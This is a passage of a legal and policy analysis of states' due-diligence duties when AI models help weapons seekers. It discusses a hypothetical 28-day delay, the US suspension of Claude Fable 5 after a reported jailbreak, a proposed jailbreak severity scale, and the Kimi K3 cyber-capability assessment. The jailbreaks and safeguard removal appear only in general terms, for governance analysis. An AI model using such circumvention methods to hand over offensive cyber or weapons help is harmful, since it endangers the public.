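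Under Article 14(3), a breach of the duty to prevent help to weapons seekers lasts as long as the event itself, which ran from 20 June to 5 July. The Commission notes that a state can progressively aggravate such a breach by failing to suppress the event. But it also describes duties that concern only the first occurrence. For example, a duty to prevent the publication of certain information may serve no purpose once the information is published. A could argue that weapons advice is similar, and that the event ended once the group had its answer. That argument might be right for a single decisive answer, but it is less convincing for 15 days of use in which the group could bring the model a new problem each day.

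Article 30 requires a state responsible for a continuing wrong to stop it and, if circumstances require, to promise that it will not happen again. The article applies only to a state already in breach, so if a state cleared a model without fault, its duty to act on a warning comes from its original duty to prevent. If A then does not meet that duty and the group receives help, Article 30 also requires A to end its failure by taking proper measures.

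How long a breach lasts can affect what the state owes. In the *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration, France had failed to return two agents to a Pacific island where it had agreed to keep them for three years. The tribunal held that the seriousness and duration of the breach both mattered to reparation.

### When does a state know?

A credible outside report seems enough to start a state's duty to act, although that duty may at first require only checks and cautious temporary measures. The Court did not ask whether Iran had verified the embassy's calls for help, and the Srebrenica test covers risks that a state should normally have learned of. A would like to be treated as knowing of the danger only from 24 June, when its own institute confirmed the finding, but this would let a state postpone its duties by working slowly.

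A report's credibility depends on what it contains. If researchers name the exact version of the model, describe a method that others can repeat and give the institute the results in confidence, the institute should test their claim immediately. An anonymous post claiming that a chatbot explained how to make anthrax might warrant an hour of review.

The case is harder when the company knows of the danger and the state does not, because a private company's knowledge does not automatically count as the state's. But in the Corfu Channel case, the Court held that a state cannot answer a request for an explanation just by saying it did not know. It may have to show how it used the "means of information and inquiry at its disposal". A state that hosts a leading AI company but has no system for receiving the company's warnings would have little evidence that it had used those means.

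Companies learn a great deal after release. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report published in September, describes five cases in which people used the company's Claude models for research that could support biological weapons:

- A platform for life scientists sought help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity, at a military research institute.
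- A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals.
- A customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude draft a complete grant application on how viruses related to smallpox evade the immune system, in about an hour.
- A researcher built an atlas of animal venoms and a system for designing new toxins from them, with painkillers as one stated aim.
- A researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme and told Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports.

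Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and does not treat the cases as evidence of an imminent attack. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable potential for both medical and military use.

The cases still show that a government can learn of a danger much later than the company does. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic's filter blocked the request in May, and the company investigated before sharing its findings with other AI laboratories and government authorities. The public learned of the case in September. A government that the company did not contact would have had no obvious way to learn of it before then.

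A duty to report would not alert the state to every misuse. The chikungunya platform used a service whose provider kept no record of the content, so the provider could have missed what its users were doing. Anthropic argues that providers need to retain some data to identify misuse. A state that requires companies to report misuse but lets them keep no records may receive very few reports.

### What the state might have to do

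A state's responses can range from asking questions to ending all access to the model. Existing law does not set out these responses for AI, so even the better-supported duties below depend on analogy.

| Step | Support in existing law | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Good, from due diligence and from Albania's failure to inquire | A fixed time limit for checking reports |
| Require a fix | Good, if the state can reasonably obtain one | An express duty to have unsafe models repaired |
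| Restrict users or functions | Good, if the danger is serious and the state has the means | Automatic restriction after a set number of days |
| Recall | Limited to cases where lesser steps would not be enough | An express duty to withdraw models that give uplift |
| Warn other states | Good for a specific, imminent danger, weaker for a general finding of uplift | Routine exchange of test results |

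An investigation has to cover how people have used the model as well as what it can do. If A's institute only repeats the researchers' experiment, it will confirm the uplift without learning whether anyone has exploited it. The company can search its records for similar requests, and a diligent state would ask it to do so on the first day.

A fix might be a filter that recognises the new jailbreak. If no reliable fix is available, the state could have the company block the dangerous subject or let only verified laboratories ask about it. Blocking individual users is often less effective. After Anthropic banned the accounts linked to the chikungunya platform, the operator regained access within days and also sent sensitive requests to more permissive models from other companies. A state that restricts one model should therefore tell other developers what to look for.

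Warning other states is the last step in the table, but a state need not finish the other steps first. Corfu Channel supports both a general notice about a danger and a direct warning to those about to encounter it. For AI, the state might give other governments a general notice that a named model can help with nerve agents, or warn B directly that a group on its territory appears to be making one. Either could be confidential, because a public description of the jailbreak would let more people use it.

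*From Compute to Coercion*, the abstract of a paper on AI-enabled harm short of armed force, proposes that states carry out their due diligence partly through the companies that supply computing power. States could require these companies to identify customers, preserve records, report defined high-risk activity and suspend access in particular cases. The paper does not claim that international law already places a general duty of diligence on the companies.

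### Who has the power to withdraw a model?

The European Union has the most complete set of powers on paper. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, and the European Commission's AI Office enforces it for those models. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a serious risk. Articles 91 and 92 let the Commission demand documents and evaluate models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that a provider can be fined for refusing access.

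The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". These requests are backed by fines. The Commission can order risk reduction only if its evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk to the Union. Before asking for any measure, the office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and the Commission can make the provider's promises binding. The dialogue is optional, so the office could skip it in an emergency.

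These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the first real test of the rules. By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Questioning a company is a much weaker step than a recall, and the office prefers to begin with technical discussions, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) explains.

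A European recall would also remove the model only from the EU market, so a group in Asia could go on using it on servers in the United States. The country that hosts the company and its servers can usually do more to stop such use.

*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reported in September that government review in the United States still relies on voluntary consultations between AI companies and federal officials. The government can sometimes use powers written for other purposes, as it did in June 2026 with an export-control order against one model.

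Members of Congress have proposed replacing this arrangement. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None had become law by 4 December. All three would put a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would make developers obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which could let officials learn of misuse much earlier. Most of that draft's measures would not start for 18 months.

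### Is it a failure to have no recall power?

It is a weak defence in international law for a government without a recall power to say that it did everything its own law allowed. A state cannot rely on its own law to excuse a breach, and its legislature is as much an organ of the state as its testing institute. In the Srebrenica case the Court considered legal limits on Serbia's influence, but those were limits on what a state may do abroad, whereas a state can change its own statutes.

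Resolution 1540 requires states to have "effective" laws. B could argue that a state with several leading AI companies lacks such laws if no official can stop a model that is helping someone make a chemical weapon. If that argument succeeded, the state could be in breach before any group got help from a model.

State A would reply that no rule in force mentions recall and that a state may choose its own means. That is a good answer if A can obtain an urgent court order, use emergency powers or prosecute a company that knowingly continues to assist a weapons maker. If A can only ask the company to stop, the answer is weak, because the company may well agree but A could do nothing if it refused. A country that hosts a highly capable model and has no enforceable way to stop dangerous use has probably failed to exercise due diligence. A country that hosts no such models can reasonably spend its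 effort elsewhere.

### How quickly, and at what cost?

Withdrawing a model can also hurt people. A hospital may use it to check drug interactions, and a government's cyber-defence team may use it to find weaknesses before attackers do. A recall based on a mistaken report could leave patients and networks less safe without preventing any harm. Due diligence requires reasonable measures, so a court should consider these losses as well as the harm from a possible weapon.

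Biology makes the choice harder because the same question can serve a vaccine developer and a weapons maker. Anthropic concluded from its venom and toxin cases that a filter alone cannot allow the beneficial uses while preventing the harmful ones, because it cannot reliably detect an expert user's intent. The company prefers to offer advanced biological help only to users it has verified. Verification would let many hospitals and vaccine laboratories continue their work during a restriction, although a small laboratory without the right paperwork might lose access for weeks.

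The state should also act faster when a measure is easy to undo. The company can lift a temporary block on a hosted model within hours if the report of danger proves wrong, but nobody can take back advice that a group has already received. The state therefore has good reason to impose a narrow block after a credible report and wait for confirmation before considering a recall. A report that a model helps with a contagious pathogen would justify a faster and broader block than a report that it helps with a minor cyberattack.

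A might claim that it kept the whole model online because essential services depended on it. Article 25 of the ILC Articles allows a plea of necessity only where breaking an obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". The breach must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, and a state that contributed to the emergency cannot use the plea. Keeping the whole model online would probably not count as the only way to protect those services if the company could have kept hospitals connected while blocking nerve-agent questions from everyone else.

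### Country A's 28 days

A took four weeks to restrict the model, while Albania had less than two hours to warn the ships. The comparison is unfair to A in one respect, because Albania knew the mines were there and A had to find out whether the report was right. Two weeks to fully confirm the report may be reasonable if the institute needed secure facilities and outside experts.

Doing nothing else in those two weeks is harder to justify. On 11 June, nine days before the group began, A could have sent the report to the company, asked it to search its records and requested a temporary block on the method the researchers had used. If a narrow block would have had little effect on ordinary users, A's failure to seek one looks like poor diligence, although the consequences appeared only on 20 June. B would still have to show that this failure was manifest, and A could point to the lack of any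 known misuse.

A's position after 24 June is much weaker. It knew that the model gave serious uplift but left it unrestricted for another 14 days, and the group was still using it for the first 11. A would need a specific explanation. A court might accept some of the delay if the company spent those days building a filter because every cruder block also cut off poison-control centres. It would not accept a delay caused by waiting for a minister to return from holiday.

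The group stopped on 5 July for reasons unrelated to A. Although the last three days before the restriction show that A had still not acted, they therefore do not extend the breach of the duty to prevent unless someone else was using the model for a weapon.

B also complains that it learned nothing until October. A did not know about the group, so it could not have warned B directly. But A could have sent other governments a confidential notice on 24 June, and it could have asked the company to identify anyone who had used the model in the way the researchers described. If the company's records would have led to the group within a day or two, A was largely to blame for not knowing, and B lost more than three months in which it could have searched for the weapon.

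## What happened when the United States suspended Claude Fable 5?

In June 2026 the United States government suspended Claude Fable 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic, three days after its release and within about a day of hearing of a jailbreak. The hypothetical Country A took 28 days to restrict its model. United States officials feared that Claude Fable 5 could help people carry out cyberattacks, and they lifted the suspension 18 days after imposing it. This is the closest real example of a government reversing a clearance, although it is unclear how far the government had cleared the model.

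### Tests before release

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems. It released Fable 5 to the public with filters meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. A serious jailbreak of Fable 5 could therefore have given anyone an ability the company had reserved for defenders.

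In the weeks before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, none of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. But the British institute got past some of the safeguards, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS that cites Anthropic's documentation.

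On 2 June President Donald Trump had signed an executive order to make such testing more formal. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models the framework covered, using a threshold based on classified tests of cyber capability. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing or "preclearance". The framework was not due until 1 August, so the agencies that tested Fable 5 were working under older, informal arrangements.

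The Financial Times reported that agencies within the Commerce Department, which later issued the order against Fable 5, had tested the model and approved it for launch days before its release. Its report, published in The Irish Times as *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, attributed this to "people close to the matter". A Reuters report, published in Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), gives a similar account from a person close to the company. Neither report names its sources or quotes a written approval.

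An official gave Axios an account that may conflict with the claim that the government approved the launch. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes the official as saying the administration "tried to get Anthropic to pause releasing the latest models" and failed. If officials asked for the pause before 9 June, it is hard to see how the government had approved the launch. If they asked after they heard of the jailbreak, both accounts could be true. Either way, any approval had little legal weight, because Anthropic did not need permission to release the model.

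### The order of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic first, according to the Financial Times. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then spoke to senior officials. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) dates this to Thursday 11 June, while the Financial Times dates it to the Friday.

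The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The department required a licence before any foreign national could have access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. A person close to Anthropic told the Financial Times that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

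Although the order was about foreigners, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that evening because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since the order also covered foreigners in the United States, such as a French student in Ohio or some of Anthropic's own employees.

American citizens were still legally allowed to use Fable 5. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American extremist could have kept access. That makes export control an awkward way to carry out a duty like the one in Resolution 1540, which covers non-state actors of every nationality.

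The shutdown also hurt people who used the models for cyber defence. More than a hundred technology and security executives wrote to the government, saying it had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). A British MP said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. Helen Toner, who directs a security research centre at Georgetown University, told the Financial Times that the order cut off allied governments just when they were supposed to be using the models for cyber defence.

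### Two accounts of the same jailbreak

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both the government and Anthropic had found the jailbreak. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Other officials told Politico they had spent hours asking the company to work with them.

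In its statement that evening, Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The flaws it found were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that recalling models over such narrow findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments" in the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

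Anthropic's account changed in one respect over the next two weeks. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, the company acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. It added that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own older and less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the help described in Amazon's report gave an attacker almost no advantage over what was already available. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they covered the tasks in the report, so they are weaker evidence of what a determined attacker might have obtained by developing the technique further.

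The two sides were partly arguing about different things. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because none exceeded Mythos's level of capability. That claim concerned what the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed, while Anthropic's concerned what this jailbreak had extracted, so both could be true. Whether a shutdown was justified depended on how likely someone was to get from the narrow jailbreak to the model's full capability, and neither side published an estimate of that.

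Accounts also differ on how much warning the company had. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the government had not previously told the company of any threat to national security. But Politico's account of several calls, in which Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow, fits the officials' claim that they asked for action first. The officials probably did ask, but without giving the company evidence it found convincing. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives sent Lutnick a letter asking when officials first raised the concern, which technical tests supported it, and whether rival models had the same capability (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

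Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to.

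### How the models came back

Mythos 5 returned first. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could provide it without a licence to a list of approved organisations, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Selected users could therefore use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while Fable 5 stayed offline, which makes sense if the main worry was who had access.

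On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious use, and to help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Due diligence would require a state to do similar monitoring after clearing a model, but here the government obtained these promises by negotiating with one company.

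Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The new filter also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, so it is weak evidence that the filter would stop a different jailbreak.

According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that summary is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that the department had found inadequate on 12 June, though strong safeguards can still have a gap worth closing.

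### Is access to a hosted model an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds cited in the letter. The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department inform a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. Lawyers call such a notice an "is informed" letter, and it takes effect immediately, without public consultation.

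Both grounds require an export. The main difficulty is whether someone who types a question and reads the answer has received any controlled technology. The user's location is a lesser difficulty, because US law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be controlling.

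| Possible export | Argument for control | Argument against |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | They are the technology itself | They stay on the company's servers, so ordinary users never receive them |
| The model's answers | Some may contain information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as hacking software | The letter named the models and did not identify any such items |
| Access to the running model | Users can train an imitation on a very large number of its answers | The department had long treated remote use of software as outside export control |

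For ordinary users, the dispute is mostly about access. The department had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares the model with ordinary programs. The rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States cover source code, which people can read, but not the version a computer runs, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from that version. The essay argues that if this possibility does not make sharing the runnable version a controlled release, the possibility of imitating a model should not make access to it one either. It calls the government's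 reading "a considerable stretch".

Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, was more sympathetic. He found the legal authority plausible but thought that to ban all foreign access, the government would need to show that the safeguards were inadequate. The critics seem to have the better argument about ordinary users, but the government's case is stronger for foreign employees who handle the weights directly.

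The one lawsuit that Mayer Brown and the Harvard essay describe ended before a court settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case after access returned, as its lawyers explain in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. In August a federal judge ruled for Anthropic in a separate dispute, over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). That ruling did not address the export order, though some observers had suspected that the order was part of the same dispute, which the administration denied.

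### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that the company and the government had no agreed way to say how serious a jailbreak was. In early July Anthropic published a draft scale, on which it had worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level comes from adding scores for four things:

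- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

Assessors may raise the resulting level if they think it understates the danger, but they may not lower it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools is CJS-0 whatever its other features. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before then would have been serious, but today it would rate CJS-0 because ordinary scanners detect the flaw. If Anthropic's account of Amazon's report is accurate, the jailbreak in that report would presumably also rate at or near CJS-0.

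Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools helps decide which jailbreak to fix first, but it is a poor guide to what a state owes other countries. If five companies' models could all help with the same attack, a jailbreak of any one of them might rate CJS-0, even though the attack had become easier for everyone. To meet a duty to prevent harm, a state would have to consider the five models together rather than point out that each was no worse than the other four.

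CNAS proposes similar criteria but would have government agencies apply them. CAISI and the NSA would receive reports, reproduce the jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and choose a response, ranging from a repair to identity checks to ending public access. This is closer to what due diligence requires of a state, because the government would not depend on the developer's view of how serious the problem was.

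### What the case means for state responsibility

The suspension shows that a state can reverse a clearance within days, on thin evidence and without a settled procedure. In a later dispute, a court could use that past conduct to judge what the state was able to do, as in the Tehran case. If the United States left a hosted model online for a month after learning that it helped people make nerve agents, a claimant could cite the June 2026 suspension as evidence that the government could have acted faster.

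The legal tool might fit a case involving a chemical weapon better. The same export law allows "is informed" letters about activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. It would still be unclear whether access to a model is an export, but that would not excuse the United States under international law, because Congress could remove the doubt.

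The suspension is not evidence that states have a duty to recall dangerous models. A practice becomes customary law only if states follow it because they believe the law requires it. Lutnick relied on American export law and the risk of foreign military intelligence, and the published accounts of the letter mention no duty to other countries. The reversal also does not prove that the earlier tests were careless. The testers had looked mainly for broad jailbreaks, and Amazon found what Anthropic describes as a narrow one. The government let the model return with one more filter.

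Fable 5 was suspected of helping with cyberattacks, which no weapons treaty covers. No one reported an attack that resulted from the jailbreak. Semafor reported, citing unnamed sources, that the government suspected a China-linked group of having used it, but Semafor could not establish what evidence officials had. Under the Srebrenica approach, a claim for failure to prevent a harmful event would fail if no such event occurred, however poor the testing had been. No state alleged a breach of international law. Politicians in France and Britain complained instead that a foreign government could switch off technology their countries relied on.

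The United States could suspend both models within hours because they ran on computers that Anthropic and its partners controlled. A letter to the company would have achieved much less if anyone had been able to download the weights on 9 June.

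## What if the model's weights are already public?

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up the control that let Anthropic switch off Fable 5, and neither the company nor its government can get the copies back. A state that learns of a danger only after publication can do much less about it, so a court would have more reason to examine what the state did before publication.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

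Weights are files, so anyone who downloads them can copy them to another machine and run the model without contacting the developer. The copies keep working even if the developer deletes its own, and nobody has to replace an old copy with a safer version. Users can also remove a released model's safeguards, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, a December 2026 post by Britain's AI Security Institute. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) make the same points in *Beyond the Binary* and add that current governance frameworks are not equipped for the risks.

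The developer also can't see what people do with downloaded copies of the model. Anthropic could investigate the chikungunya request because it passed through the company's own systems. When someone runs a downloaded copy, the developer has no account to ban and no records to search. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) also contrasts downloaded models with hosted services, and adds that the developer is less able to update safeguards on downloaded ones.

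The size of the largest models limits who can run them. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. Most people who want to use K3 will therefore rent computers or go through a company that hosts it, and governments can regulate those providers. But a well-funded group can buy its own hardware, and smaller models run on a good desktop.

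### Why more care is due before publication

A duty of effort requires a state to do only what is within its power. In the Srebrenica case, the ICJ asked what measures Serbia could have taken. If thousands of people in dozens of countries hold copies of a model, a court could not fault the state for failing to withdraw those copies, whether or not impossibility counts as a formal defence.

It makes sense to expect extra care from a state when it decides whether to allow publication, because that is the last point when it can still control the model. Otherwise, a state would owe less because it had allowed a riskier kind of release, and a government could reduce its legal exposure by encouraging companies to publish their models' weights.

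The pulp mills case offers some support for requiring a better assessment when a model's weights will be published. The ICJ required an assessment before the project and, where necessary, monitoring afterwards. Monitoring is useful partly because it lets a state correct what the assessment got wrong, but nobody can correct a mistake in published weights. The seabed chamber's view that riskier activities call for more diligence supports the same conclusion. No court has applied either idea to the publication of software, so this is an argument by analogy.

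In practice, conditions such as a six-month limit or notice of changes would not bind people who hold copies of published weights. The state should therefore account for the better tools that users will have a year or two later, as well as testing the model without safeguards and with fine-tuning. If a model's results fall just below the state's limit for unacceptable uplift, it might be reasonable to release it as a hosted service but not to publish its weights.

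The state's duty would still be to try to prevent harm. Even if it had tested the model carelessly, it would not breach that duty until the harmful event occurred, perhaps months after the weights were published, when it could no longer do anything about it. The state would be responsible for not trying when it could, though the timing may look unfair.

Often there is no government decision to examine. The American executive order of June 2026 set up only voluntary testing, so it does not require a company to seek approval before publishing a model's weights. A claimant would then have to argue that the state was obliged to have a law requiring this. Resolution 1540 helps somewhat, because it requires states to control exports of materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It defines these materials to include technology covered by relevant treaties and arrangements or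 included on national control lists. But a state that has never listed AI weights could argue, with good support in the text, that the definition leaves them out.

China has started to create a formal decision point for open releases. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The Fable 5 order treated access to a hosted model as an export, but the Chinese draft would not restrict such access and would instead cover transfers of the underlying technology. Exporters had to register transfers of the listed technologies from that day, before the rules were final (Yicai Global, *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*, 2026). Within a week, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster reported that two developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had completed registration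 for open releases (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026).

Registration would make it hard for China to say later that it had not known of a release. But it is weak evidence of care, because the draft allows automatic licences for open-source exports, and an automatic licence does not show that anyone tested the model for weapons uplift. The draft also excludes technology that is already public, which is sensible because an export licence cannot control a file that anyone can download.

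### Kimi K3: a warning before publication

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The day after the release, President Xi Jinping urged a Shanghai conference to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", as The Wire China reported. On 23 July, four days before the weights were due, the British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

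The institutes compared K3 with the strongest American models and with GLM-5.2, the open-weight model with the strongest cyber capabilities in June. The American average on ExploitBench comes from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76.2% on average |
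| Tasks with full code execution, out of 41 | 0 | – | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in 10 attempts | 1 | – | 6 and 7 for the most capable |

ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards exploiting them. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. The network test simulates a company with about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to finish. K3 completed the attack once, and the institutes concluded from this that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

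K3 was therefore well below the strongest models, but the tests could have overstated or understated its ability. The simulated company had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route for the attacker, and the scoring did not penalise actions that would have set off alarms, so a real network would usually be harder to attack. However, the institutes ran only some of their tests because of how K3 was hosted, and they based their overall estimate of its cyber ability on ExploitBench alone.

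K3's safeguards did not prevent it from trying to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations, so a hacker with the published weights would have had few cyber safeguards to remove. The assessment covered only cyber capabilities and did not test whether K3 could help with a pathogen or a nerve agent.

Unlike the United States, which arguably reversed a clearance with Fable 5, the institutes had not cleared K3. They also had no authority over Moonshot. Their warning, published before the weights came out, was mild and did not recommend against releasing them. Moonshot later released the weights, according to TechInformed.

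### Did the assessment put China on notice?

International law has no settled procedure for telling another state that an AI model on its territory is dangerous. The ILC Articles require an injured state to give notice of its claim, but only after the wrongful act. Under a duty to prevent, a public report can be enough to show that a state knew or should have known of a serious risk. In this case, two governments' testing bodies had published a report on a prominent Chinese model, and a major Hong Kong newspaper covered it the next day. China could hardly claim that a competent government would have missed it.

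But the report could give Chinese officials notice only that K3 would attempt cyberattacks when asked and might succeed against weak networks, not that anyone planned such an attack or that the model made it easier to build a biological or chemical weapon. A claimant could then rely only on a state's general duty regarding harmful use of its territory.

China could also point out that K3 was far behind American models already on the market. A claimant would answer that the institutes had tested those models with system-level safeguards disabled, while the public versions keep them on. For an attacker who wants a model without restrictions, GLM-5.2 is the more relevant comparison, and K3 got six steps further on average in the network attack. This seems enough to expect Chinese officials to question Moonshot before 27 July, but not to oblige them to stop the release.

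Officials in Beijing might have distrusted an assessment from a commercial and military rival. That would be a good reason to run their own tests, but not to ignore the report. Four days is very little time for testing, but a government can ask a company to delay publication. A delay is much less disruptive than a recall, because nobody depends on the weights yet. If the same report had shown serious help with a contagious pathogen, China would have been obliged at least to ask the company to wait.

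A formal channel would prevent disputes about whether a warning arrived. In late September the United States and China agreed to set one up for AI incidents, according to both governments' statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Earlier that month, Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, described a proposal for the two countries to notify each other of incidents that threaten national security. A test result may not count as an "incident" if nobody has yet misused the model. If the channel does not cover test results, it will be least useful before the weights are published, when a warning could do the most good.

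### Would this amount to a ban on open models?

If states must be sure that a model is safe before anyone publishes it, cautious governments may refuse every release. This is a serious objection because open weights are useful. The British institute's post lists private hosting, adaptation to specific tasks, open collaboration and some kinds of AI safety research among the benefits. Moonshot argues that open weights help more organisations find flaws in their own software, including old systems that get little attention. An essay in Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also calls for a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive tools can spread widely.

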